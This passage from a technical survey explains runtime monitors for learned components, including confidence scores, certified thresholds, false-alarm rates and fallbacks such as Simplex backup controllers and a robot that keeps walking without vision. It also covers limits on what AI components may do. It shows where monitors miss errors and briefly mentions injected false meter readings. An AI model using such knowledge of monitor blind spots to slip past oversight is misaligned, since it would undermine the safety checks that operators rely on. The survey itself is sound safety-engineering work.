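The shape of this curve depends on how well the score ranks the outputs. An ideal score would rank every correct output above every wrong one. If the network is right on a fraction a of inputs, a selector using this score makes no errors at any answer rate c up to a. Above that, it has to accept some wrong outputs, and its error rate is 1 − a/c. With an ideal score, a network that is right 90% of the time makes no errors up to a 90% answer rate and has a 5.3% error rate at 95%.

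Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied why real selectors fall short of this ideal. They showed that the gap in accuracy at each answer rate is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- Noise in the data, since nobody can reliably classify an ambiguous image.
- The limits of the network, which may be too simple for the task.
- Ranking error, which arises when the score places wrong outputs above correct ones.
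- Sampling error, because engineers measure the curve on a limited number of examples.
- Imperfect training and distribution shift.

Better calibration does little to reduce the ranking error. If engineers correct three overconfident scores from 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the order stays the same, so at any given answer rate the system acts on the same outputs and makes the same errors.

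Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, can change which of two images has the higher confidence when there are three or more categories. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one image with logits −2, −3 and −3 and another with 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.58 and 0.51 at a temperature of 1, but 0.41 and 0.43 at a temperature of 3. Such swaps require an unusual combination of logits, so they rarely make much difference.

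The experiments supported this. On small images in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks of different sizes but left their gaps largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging changes the order of the outputs. The researchers also trained a small extra network to predict the main network's errors from its internal features. This predictor outperformed the main network's own confidence, both plain and temperature-scaled, on the 100-category images and on photographs of car models, which shows that the ranking had room for improvement.

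Calibration still matters if a designer applies Chow's rule directly to the stated confidence or wants the threshold to vary with the consequences of stopping.

Distribution shift widened the gap. Rabanser and Papernot applied 15 kinds of distortion, including snow, fog and blur, to small images, and the curve fell further below the ideal as the distortions became more severe. Shift also contributed to the gap when they tested a cancer-detection network on tissue images from a different hospital system than the one that supplied its training images. Under such a shift, the most confident outputs are no longer reliably the ones for easy inputs, so a threshold chosen with one hospital's images gives little assurance about the error rate at another.

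The study counts every error equally, so a missed tumour weighs the same as a false alarm. It acknowledges that high-stakes uses often need to weight errors unequally, and that its analysis would have to be extended to allow this.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A curve of errors against answer rate requires a record of which outputs were wrong. Much research on monitors uses a different test and counts how many unusual inputs a monitor flags. Guérin and colleagues, whose simulated perfect detector of unusual images still missed many errors, argue that this is the wrong target. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

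D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging inputs outside this set. Unlike the boundary of "unusual", which somebody has to draw, the scope has a clear definition, and engineers can check it on any labelled example. It also belongs to one particular network. A different network makes different errors, so a monitor that suits one may not suit the other.

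The main experiment compared six monitors on 27 datasets with two network designs, which gave 54 scenarios. Four of the monitors used softmax or energy scores, and two of those four first limited unusually large values inside the network. The other two were a Mahalanobis monitor and a "box" monitor, which checks internal features against their range in the training data.

The monitors' ranking depended on the test. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it didn't stand out as much when the researchers counted how many unusual images each monitor caught. An engineer who chose a monitor from published scores for unusual images could therefore pick the wrong one. The researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight for the five monitors that needed one, so the results show what these monitors could achieve with a well-chosen threshold.

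Focusing on errors also led the researchers to improve the box monitor by leaving misclassified training images out of its record of normal features. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and including such images makes the boxes too large. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68%.

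To count errors, engineers need labelled examples of the conditions in which the errors occur, and they can't label conditions that nobody has thought of. This is a reason to keep monitors that look for unusual inputs, while judging them by the errors they catch.

Dario and colleagues did this in their runway-detection experiment, measuring three quantities as shares of all images. Safety gain is the share where the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard is the share where it accepts a wrong output, and availability cost is the share where it rejects a correct one. The table gives their results for the ordinary test images. The last column can be calculated from the others.

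| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but about three in four of the images they rejected had correct outputs. The error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would have left it at 20.2%, and the image-property monitor on its own did hardly better than chance. The position monitor deserves more lenient judgment because it checks whether the aircraft is on the kind of approach the system was designed for, and rejecting a correct output outside those conditions may be right.

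The image-property monitor rejected every image with heavy noise but did poorly on some other distortions. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0%.

### Choosing a threshold for unknown conditions

A monitor with a good ranking can still fail if engineers tune its threshold on the wrong data. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 24 monitors built from four methods, three image collections and two network designs. They exposed each monitor to nine threats, the same kinds of unusual images Guérin and colleagues used.

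For each threat, the researchers chose thresholds using four different sets of tuning images:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested every threshold on new ordinary images mixed with the threat in question. Tuning on examples of that same threat worked best. When the threat was not known in advance, tuning on ordinary images alone worked better than adding examples of the eight other threats. In one example, the mixture of threats spread out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs so widely that the resulting threshold suited the actual threat poorly, which may explain this result.

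The comparison uses ranks, so it shows which tuning data worked better but not by how much. It still casts doubt on published results from monitors that researchers tuned and tested on the same kind of disturbance, because a monitor in operation may face a kind that nobody included in the tuning or test data.

The threshold also depends on which metric engineers maximise. A common choice is the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were real errors. In 116 of 864 early experiments, maximising F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image. The researchers then tried the g-mean, which is zero when a monitor rejects everything. It is the square root of the product of two shares, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted. Balancing the numbers of right and wrong outputs before computing F1 also helped, and produced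 more cautious monitors than the g-mean did.

Neither measure includes the losses that Chow's rule assigns to errors and rejections. If an error is 100 times as bad as a fallback, and the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, then rejecting everything minimizes the expected loss for any network that is wrong more than 1% of the time.

### From false-alarm rates to false alarms per hour

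Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs. Dang and colleagues found that this did worse than maximising the g-mean on both of their balanced measures. It would also be unusable in the braking car with its ten outputs a second, since wrongly rejecting 5% of them would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour,

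or one every 100 seconds.

One remedy is to trigger the fallback only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of false alarms on a given three consecutive images would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. The car would enter its fallback unnecessarily about once in 28,000 hours.

Waiting for three alarms in a row slows the reaction to real errors. The third alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 3 metres in that time. The delay grows if the monitor misses some of the bad images. If it catches each one independently with a probability of 80%, the first alarm comes after 1.25 images on average, but three alarms in a row take nearly five images. The average delay is then about 0.35 seconds, in which the car travels about 5 metres.

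The gain is also much smaller than in the simple calculation, because consecutive images are nearly identical. A patch of glare that causes a false alarm in one image will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 3.6 bursts, averaging ten images each. Since 81% of the bursts last at least three images, the rule of three removes only about a fifth of them, and the car still enters its fallback unnecessarily about 2.9 times an hour. That is roughly 80,000 times the rate calculated for independent false alarms.

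Engineers therefore need to count false alarms over whole drives or whole tasks, since a rate per image doesn't reveal how the alarms cluster.

### Certified thresholds

A threshold may perform well on a limited set of examples by luck. In the invented table above, the best threshold let through only two errors, but another 1,000 images might easily have produced five. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a way to certify a threshold by statistical testing. Engineers first set a limit on the error rate and a small allowed probability δ that the certification is wrong. For each candidate threshold, they calculate how likely results as good as those observed would be if its error rate exceeded the limit. They certify the threshold only if this probability is low enough.

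For example, engineers might want a robot's monitor to raise a false alarm in at most 10% of successful attempts at a task, with δ also set to 10%. One candidate threshold causes four false alarms in 80 successful attempts. If its true false-alarm rate were 10%, the chance of four or fewer would be 8.8%, which is below δ, so the threshold passes. That observed rate of 5%, half the limit, is the highest that passes with 80 attempts, because the chance of five or fewer false alarms would be 17.7%.

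Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so each test has to be stricter. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this kind of risk control works regardless of how good the model is. With a poor model, there may be no threshold to certify.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to robots. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements. Their monitor is a small network that computes a failure score from the model's internal features at each step. It raises an alarm the first time the score reaches the threshold.

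They set two requirements at once. The first limits the share of successful attempts with any alarm, so repeated alarms in one attempt count only once. The second sets a minimum for early detection, the share of failed attempts in which the alarm comes no later than the failure. They tested 181 candidate thresholds in order, starting from 40 points along the list and continuing from each until a test failed. With δ at 10%, each test used a significance level of 0.25%. In the example with 80 attempts, this level would allow only one false alarm.

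The researchers ran the procedure 14 times on simulated tasks, each time keeping some tasks out of both training and calibration. With a limit of 20% on false alarms and a minimum of 35% for early detection, they could certify a threshold in seven runs. In the other seven, the procedure returned no threshold, so designers would learn before deployment that the monitor can't meet the requirements. With a 10% limit on false alarms, they found no early-detection target they could certify in at least half of the runs.

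The next table compares the average results with those of a conformal threshold, which the researchers computed from the highest score in each successful calibration attempt. Both methods had a 20% limit on false alarms.

| Method | False alarms, familiar tasks | Early detection, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Early detection, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test (7 certified runs) | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
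| Conformal threshold (14 runs) | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |

On familiar tasks, the certified thresholds met both requirements in all seven runs, while the conformal threshold stayed within the false-alarm limit in eight of 14. The conformal result is roughly what the theory predicts, since the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

Neither guarantee covers new tasks. On those tasks, the certified thresholds stayed within the false-alarm limit in five of seven runs and reached the early-detection minimum in four, whereas the conformal threshold met the false-alarm limit in three of 14. Part of this advantage comes from the certified thresholds being more cautious, which left a wide margin below the limit but meant they detected far fewer failures. The comparison also leaves out the runs in which certification failed, and the failure times are approximate because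 the researchers used another AI model to label them from video.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculated what an alarm means for the person who receives it. If a share π of attempts fail, the false-alarm limit is α and the detection minimum is β, then the probability that an alarm is real is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

About 58% of the simulated attempts failed, so with α at 20% and β at 35%, at least 71% of alarms are real. This result depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If only 1% of attempts failed, the same formula would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms are real. A system that seldom fails therefore needs a much lower false-alarm limit, and certifying that limit takes far more data. For a limit of 0.1%, even a single candidate threshold would have to produce no false alarms in about 2,300 successful attempts.

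## What does a system do when confidence falls too low?

An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do next. The four main kinds of automatic fallback differ in how much of the system's normal job it can still do.

| Fallback | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sensor | A walking robot stops using its camera | The remaining sensors are good enough for the task |
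| Slow down | A car drops from 54 to 36 km/h in heavy glare | A lower speed reduces the danger |
| Use a backup controller | A simple, verified program flies an aircraft in place of a neural network | The backup controller takes over while it can still keep the aircraft safe |
| Stop in a minimal risk condition | A driverless car pulls over and parks | The car can reach a safe place to stop |

A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that an automated vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip. Where it stops matters, because a car standing in a live motorway lane is stable but still in danger. Designers can combine fallbacks, for example by making the car slow down at the first alarm and stop if the alarm persists. The system can also ask a person to take over, but this depends on someone being ready in time.

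### Stopping or staying in the air

Stopping is often a good fallback for a car, because a stationary car needs nothing more from its software. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its fallback has to keep flying it until it lands. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can shut down safely after a fault, and fail-operational if it has to keep working.

The right fallback can depend on what the vehicle is doing. In the simulations of *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, an aircraft taxiing along a runway brakes to a stop when its camera network becomes unreliable. A drone attempting a camera-guided landing climbs away instead, using only its internal measurements of orientation and velocity. Climbing gives the drone more time, but it still has to land before its battery runs out.

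Switching a device off can also come too late. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) discusses an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup controller turns off the insulin pump, the most cautious action available, but this can't remove insulin the patient has already received. If the learned controller has delivered too much, the patient's blood glucose may still fall dangerously low.

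### How early an alarm has to come

The same problem arises in the braking car. Let v be its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that starts braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds covers 3 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, or 21.75 metres in total. If a wet road halves the braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 3 + 37.5 = 40.5 metres to stop.

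Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. On the dry road, the car stops with about 8 metres to spare. On the wet road, it reaches the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. Even if the monitor is always right, an alarm raised when the pedestrian is already within the stopping distance may reduce the speed of the impact but can't prevent the collision.

Engineers can therefore learn little about safety from a monitor's detection rate unless they also check when the detections come. In the earlier example, waiting for three alarms in a row delayed the reaction by about 0.35 seconds on average, which would increase the stopping distance on a dry road from 21.75 to 27 metres.

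Slowing down early shortens a later stop. At 10 metres per second, the car needs about 10 metres to stop on the dry road and 19 metres on the wet one. Reducing the speed by a third cuts both distances by more than half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A car can therefore slow down on weak evidence and stop fully only when the alarm is stronger.

### The recoverable set

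Hobbs and colleagues show that a system can be unharmed but not safe, using the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet violated the safety requirement because it hasn't hit the wall, but it can no longer stop in time. The recoverable set excludes such states because the backup controller couldn't prevent the crash.

If the backup controller only applies the brakes, the recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance to an obstacle that leaves the car enough room to stop. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead is inside the set on a dry road but outside it on a wet one. If the road were wet and the software assumed it was dry, it would calculate a margin of 8 metres even though the car could not stop in time.

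Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model. One remedy is a model that allows for a range of behaviour. For the car, engineers could assume the weakest braking they consider plausible, but the car would then have to drive more slowly or keep a longer distance on dry roads too. The set also depends on the backup controller. A controller that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake may recover from situations where braking alone would fail.

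### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a control design that Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified. The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe if it takes over while the system is inside the backup's recoverable set. The switching logic, which engineers also verify, chooses which controller to use.

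Before a command takes effect, the switching logic checks whether it would take the system out of the recoverable set within the next time step. If so, the backup controller takes over. Suppose the braking car checks ten times a second and travels 1.5 metres between checks. If a pedestrian is 24 metres ahead, the network can leave the brakes off, because the car will still have 22.5 metres at the next check and needs only 21.75 to stop. At 23 metres, leaving the brakes off would leave only 21.5 metres at the next check, so the backup controller brakes immediately.

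Phan and colleagues list three ways to check whether the system could leave the recoverable set in one step. Engineers can shrink the set by the largest change possible in one step and switch to the fallback whenever the system leaves the smaller set. They can simulate one step, if the system's behaviour is predictable enough. Or they can compute every state the system could reach in one step and test whether any of them lies outside the set. Hodge and colleagues describe a related design by Musau and others, which computes the states reachable over a short period in real time and passes control from a learned controller to a safety controller when it detects a potentially unsafe state.

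The F-16 rescue in May 2016 is a real case of switching based on the aircraft's state, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The pilot was unconscious and did not respond to the audible altitude warning in the cockpit or to his instructor's radio calls to recover. The automatic system took over as the instructor shouted for the third time.

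The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet every second, so a trigger a few seconds later could have been useless. The system reacted to the coming collision, so it would also have acted if an alert pilot had misjudged the dive.

### Low confidence or a dangerous state

A state trigger, such as the switching logic in Simplex, acts when the system is about to leave the recoverable set, regardless of the confidence score. In the earlier examples, it would not act on the empty, snowy road, where a confidence trigger might slow the car, but it could brake for the child running out between parked cars.

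State triggers can also fail, because the switching logic has to know the state. If the network misses a pedestrian and the car has no other way to detect people, the calculated distance to the nearest obstacle is wrong, and the car appears to be well inside the recoverable set until it hits the pedestrian. A confidence trigger might detect that the image is unusual or that several networks disagree about it.

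*Closing the Loop* makes a similar criticism of existing safety filters, which check and correct individual actions. These filters usually assume either perfect knowledge of the state or an estimate of known accuracy, and neither assumption holds once a camera network fails.

The two triggers also differ in timing. A state trigger can fire at the last moment when the backup controller still works, so it rarely interrupts the component unnecessarily. A confidence score may drop at any time, regardless of the distance left for braking. A car that relies on a confidence trigger therefore has to drive so that its fallback would work at any moment.

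### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, once the advanced controller had produced an unrecoverable command, the system disabled it until a person re-enabled it. This was reasonable, because the design treated the advanced controller as a black box and did nothing to correct whatever had caused the bad command. But a single bad command could leave a vehicle with its slower, simpler controller for the rest of a mission.

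The Neural Simplex Architecture, by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the network automatically and retrains it while the backup controller is in charge. They tested it on a simulated rover that drives to a target past 12 obstacles. From its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover can brake within 0.2 metres. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors gives a threshold of 0.41 metres. When the rover is at full speed, the backup controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than that. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

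This gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. If both were 0.41 metres, the rover could move a centimetre away from an obstacle, return control to the network, move a centimetre closer and switch away from it again. Phan and colleagues also describe a second method, which simulates the network and the system for several steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger another switch in that time. Neither method affects safety, because the switching logic keeps checking every command after the network regains control.

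Hysteresis also works for confidence scores. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a robot that stops using its camera when a reliability score falls below 0.5 and starts again only when the score reaches 0.8. Suppose the score goes from 0.6 to 0.45, 0.55, 0.48, 0.7 and 0.85. With a single threshold of 0.5, the robot would switch four times, but with hysteresis it switches only twice, turning the camera off at 0.45 and back on at 0.85. However, it spends longer without vision, including some moments when the image may have been usable.

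To retrain its network, the Neural Simplex rover keeps it running in "shadow mode" while the backup controller drives. At each step, the network proposes an action, a simulation predicts the result, and the training algorithm applies a large penalty if that result is unrecoverable. The researchers ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup controller took over in 456 of these runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. The researchers then tested the network without the backup controller from 1,000 starting positions.

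| Result in 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Produced an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover got into. But the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to a new site.

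The researchers deliberately started the artificial pancreas with a poorly trained network. The backup controller intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The simulation used a simple linear model of a patient, and the backup controller used the same kind of model to decide when to intervene.

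Training a network on a backup controller's corrections can also leave it unable to act safely on its own. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to balance, the researchers replaced each unrecoverable action during training with the backup controller's action and trained the network on the replacement. The training therefore never included the consequences of the network's own unrecoverable actions. When the researchers tested this network alone, it produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. A network that was penalized for its own unrecoverable actions produced none.

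*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless favors using the backup controller's actions to retrain the network during operation. This takes less computation and requires no model of the system, because there is no need to simulate what the network would have done. The better method may therefore depend on how good the engineers' simulation is.

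### When the fallback needs the failed sensor

A backup controller is of little use if it depends on the component that has just failed. If a drone uses a camera network to find obstacles, a backup controller that steers around obstacles needs the same network. Even landing can be dangerous, because the drone may come down on a road.

*Closing the Loop* describes fallback-safe model predictive control, which plans a fallback before anything goes wrong. Ordinary model predictive control plans a sequence of actions over the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new position. The fallback-safe version plans two sequences each time. One continues the mission with the camera network. The other uses only measurements that remain reliable and has to reach a recovery region, where the system can stay safe without the network. This fallback sequence has to succeed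 for every disturbance and every network error within limits the designers set.

Both sequences begin with the same action, so the drone can still switch to the fallback after taking it. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone ignores the latest camera estimate and follows the fallback it has already calculated. It also follows this fallback if the planner can't find a new one.

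The simulations show how this changes normal flight. In one, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on either side. The fallback-safe drone kept the near landing area within reach, slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had found a sequence of actions that would get it to the far side. Another drone flew normally and calculated its fallback only after the camera failed. By then it couldn't reach either landing area, and it crashed on the road. The fallback-safe drone had a perfect monitor in these tests, so they demonstrate the planning but don't test failure detection.

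The taxiing simulation tested both together. The researchers trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate the aircraft's position and heading on the runway, then ran the aircraft in rain, snow and at night. The planner could tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to predict when the network's errors would exceed these limits.

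They calibrated the monitor on 100 complete runs. To keep the examples independent, they took only one moment from each run, the first at which the network's error exceeded the limits. With N such failures in the calibration data, the probability that the monitor misses a new failure is at most

δ + 1 / (N + 1),

where δ is the tolerance the engineers choose. With 49 failures, for example, a δ of 8% gives a limit of 10%. The guarantee assumes that new runs have the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs.

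In 900 test runs, the rate of missed failures stayed within every limit the researchers tried. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure. But the aircraft couldn't resume taxiing after a stop, because the guarantee covers only the first failure in each run.

### Walking without vision

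The robot in *PROOF* uses the mildest kind of fallback, because it keeps walking and only stops using one sensor. It is a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot of about 15 kilograms, with a depth camera that measures the distance to the ground ahead. A network controls the robot's legs using the depth images and measurements of its joints and motion. When the reliability score drops, the robot sets everything the network has extracted from the depth images to zero.

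A network that always had vision during training would normally handle this badly, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs for it. They first trained a "teacher" network in simulation with an exact map of the terrain, but hid the map in about 40% of the runs on ordinary ground so that the teacher learned to walk with or without it. A "student" network then learned to imitate the teacher from depth images. The researchers corrupted these images for up to five seconds at a time, and during those periods the student learned to copy the teacher's blind walking.

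The table shows how often the complete system and two simpler versions crossed each terrain in simulation, with 100 runs per terrain and strongly corrupted images.

| Terrain | No training without vision | Training without vision, no switch | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Up stairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
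| Down stairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from teaching the robot to walk without vision. Adding the uncertainty estimate and the switch raised the success rate by a further 4 to 22 percentage points. A monitor would have achieved little here if the robot had not learned to walk blind.

The corruptions in this test were stronger versions of those used in training. In a separate test of the switch, the reliability score missed about 3% of corrupted moments when the type of corruption was familiar, but 24% when it was stripes or reflection-like patches, which had not appeared in training. The researchers also disturbed the real robot's camera, making five attempts for each combination of disturbance, speed and terrain. The robot succeeded in every attempt on flat ground. On stairs, artificial motion blur reduced its success to three of five attempts at 0.5 metres per second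 and two of five at 1 metre per second.

The fallback also doesn't cover everything the robot can do. With working vision, the robot can jump across gaps and climb onto high platforms, but it can't jump a gap without seeing it, so Wang and colleagues tested the fallback only on ordinary terrain and stairs. During jumps with clear images, the score wrongly indicated corruption in 0.4% of control steps. At 50 steps a second, this is about 12 steps a minute, and one could come just before take-off.

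Unlike the backup controller in Simplex, the blind walking is learned, and nobody has verified it. These tests are the evidence that it works.

### Handing a power grid to an optimiser

A fallback can be slower than the learned component if the system has time to wait for it. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained a neural network to run a local electricity grid by adjusting its generators, batteries and transformers. The fallback is an optimiser, a program that calculates the cheapest settings that keep voltages and line loads within their limits for the current period. The neural network is faster, but it may choose badly when demand or solar generation differs from its training data.

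Each network in an ensemble predicts the range of future costs after the proposed action, and the confidence score measures how much these predictions disagree. To set the threshold, Zhang collected situations in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, then chose the level of disagreement that would trigger the fallback in 90% of them.

In simulations of a European low-voltage network, the system with this threshold switched to the optimiser in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the extra cost of violated grid limits, measured against the reference controller. With a threshold that allowed 20% of the bad situations through, it switched in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0%. Choosing the same shares of episodes at random would remove only about 76% and 62%, assuming the optimiser eliminated the extra cost wherever it took over. The score therefore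 helps to select the right episodes, but the learned controller is of limited use if the system needs its fallback in most of them.

Zhang's results also support the earlier distinction between unusual inputs and harmful errors. Standard methods based on distance from the training data were almost as good as the ensemble at detecting unusual episodes. But when Zhang ranked those episodes by how far the controller's performance had dropped, the ensemble's score correlated with the ranking at 0.61, while the correlations for the standard methods were slightly negative.

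The optimiser considers one period at a time, so it may empty a battery that the grid will need in the evening. Zhang's tests of the confidence score also included false meter readings of the kind an attacker might inject. Detecting them is useful, but an optimiser that received the same readings would calculate the wrong settings.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Systems can try several fallbacks in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a ladder with four steps for a robot that chooses among 8 or 16 candidate movements. A set of fixed rules rejects movements that would, for example, cause a collision or leave the robot unable to stop. If the rules reject every candidate, the ladder begins:

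1. The robot makes a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It reverses its recent movements to return to a position where it had a permitted option.
3. It generates a larger and more varied set of candidates over a shorter period.
4. It asks a person to take control remotely and records what happened.

The robot should always be able to stop, because the rules forbid any movement that would leave the braking manoeuvre unable to work. The later fallback steps are ways to get it working again. Low confidence doesn't directly trigger the fallback steps, but a learned model that predicts collisions and progress affects which permitted movement the robot chooses.

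Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should report how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder, since a robot that keeps stopping may have few collisions and still be useless. They report only the overall rate of ladder use, so readers can't tell whether the robot usually recovered by itself or needed a person, which would matter a great deal for staffing a control room. In 600 simulated attempts at household tasks, the complete system had a ladder-use rate of 8%, a success rate of 62% and a collision rate of 3%. With the rules but without the learned predictions, those rates were 11%, 55% and 4%. Better choices among permitted movements thus seem to reduce the need for a fallback.

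### Fallbacks chosen by language models

Designers chose the fallbacks for all of these systems in advance, but the right fallback may depend on what has gone wrong. A delivery drone may be able to land on a rooftop with high confidence, but it shouldn't if the building is on fire. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a language model to make such choices. Their system, AESOP, has to allow for the many seconds a large language model may take to answer.

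AESOP divides the work between a fast model and a slow one. The fast model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists from the drone's earlier, uneventful flights. If it finds no similar list, the system raises an alarm. This check runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. Sinha and colleagues report that the check is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies about 18 seconds per query. A car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 270 metres in that time.

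After an alarm, the slow model receives a description of the scene and a list of possible responses, such as landing in a particular field. It can also conclude that the unusual object is harmless and let the drone continue. While the drone waits for an answer, its planner permits only movements that keep every fallback on the list within reach. This guarantee depends on the slow model answering within a time limit, which the engineers estimate from the length of its answers and from field tests of the network connection. A longer time limit or a longer list gives the drone less freedom to move.

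The language model is a learned component, so it may choose the wrong response. AESOP limits the damage by letting it choose only among recovery regions that engineers have defined or checked beforehand. But as the burning building shows, a region that is safe for the drone's flight controls may still be a bad choice. No verified part of the system would correct that mistake.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before a fallback is needed. During normal operation, models that process both images and text occasionally identify places the robot could retreat to and things that could go wrong. When a monitor triggers the fallback, the robot only has to plan a path to one of these places while avoiding areas that resemble the anticipated dangers. On artificial test cases and data from a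 real walking robot, FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than a slow reasoning model queried after the fallback was triggered. It also improved safety and planning in simulation and on a real drone.

Running the slow model in advance means the robot doesn't have to wait for it in an emergency, but the model's conclusions can go out of date. A landing place that was empty at the last check may have people on it when the alarm comes. The robot then depends on its fast check of unsafe areas to detect them, just after a monitor has flagged its normal operation as unreliable.

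## How can an AI component's actions be kept within a predefined scope?

An action scope applies to every command a component issues, whereas a fallback starts when something seems to have gone wrong. The simplest scopes are limits that never change, such as a maximum speed. Other scopes permit an action in some situations and forbid it in others, which leaves the component more freedom but requires a model of the system and correct information about its current state.

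### Fixed limits

Designers can choose from five common kinds of fixed limit, or combine several of them.

| Limit | Where engineers enforce it | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The component has no connection to the controls, so a person has to enter any command | A person acting on bad advice |
| Read-only access | The data connection delivers measurements and accepts no commands | A misleading report, or no report of a fault |
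| List of permitted commands | A gateway between the component and the machine discards all other commands | A permitted command at the wrong moment |
| Caps on size and rate of change | The gateway or the machine's own controller limits each value | Many small changes that add up |
| Geographic boundary | Navigation software compares the measured position with a map | Harm inside the boundary, or a crossing due to a wrong position |

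*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) suggests that language models in industrial plants might first be used only to advise operators, for example by flagging unusual operating conditions or recommending responses to a fault, before engineers give them direct control. This protection depends on operators checking the recommendations, because approving every one unchecked in effect gives the model control.

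Caps are easy to enforce. Hobbs and colleagues describe "hard clamping", which replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. If a car's software may steer by at most 10 degrees, a request for 25 degrees becomes 10. The check needs no information about the road, which makes it reliable but crude, since steering by 10 degrees may be fine in a car park but disastrous on a motorway.

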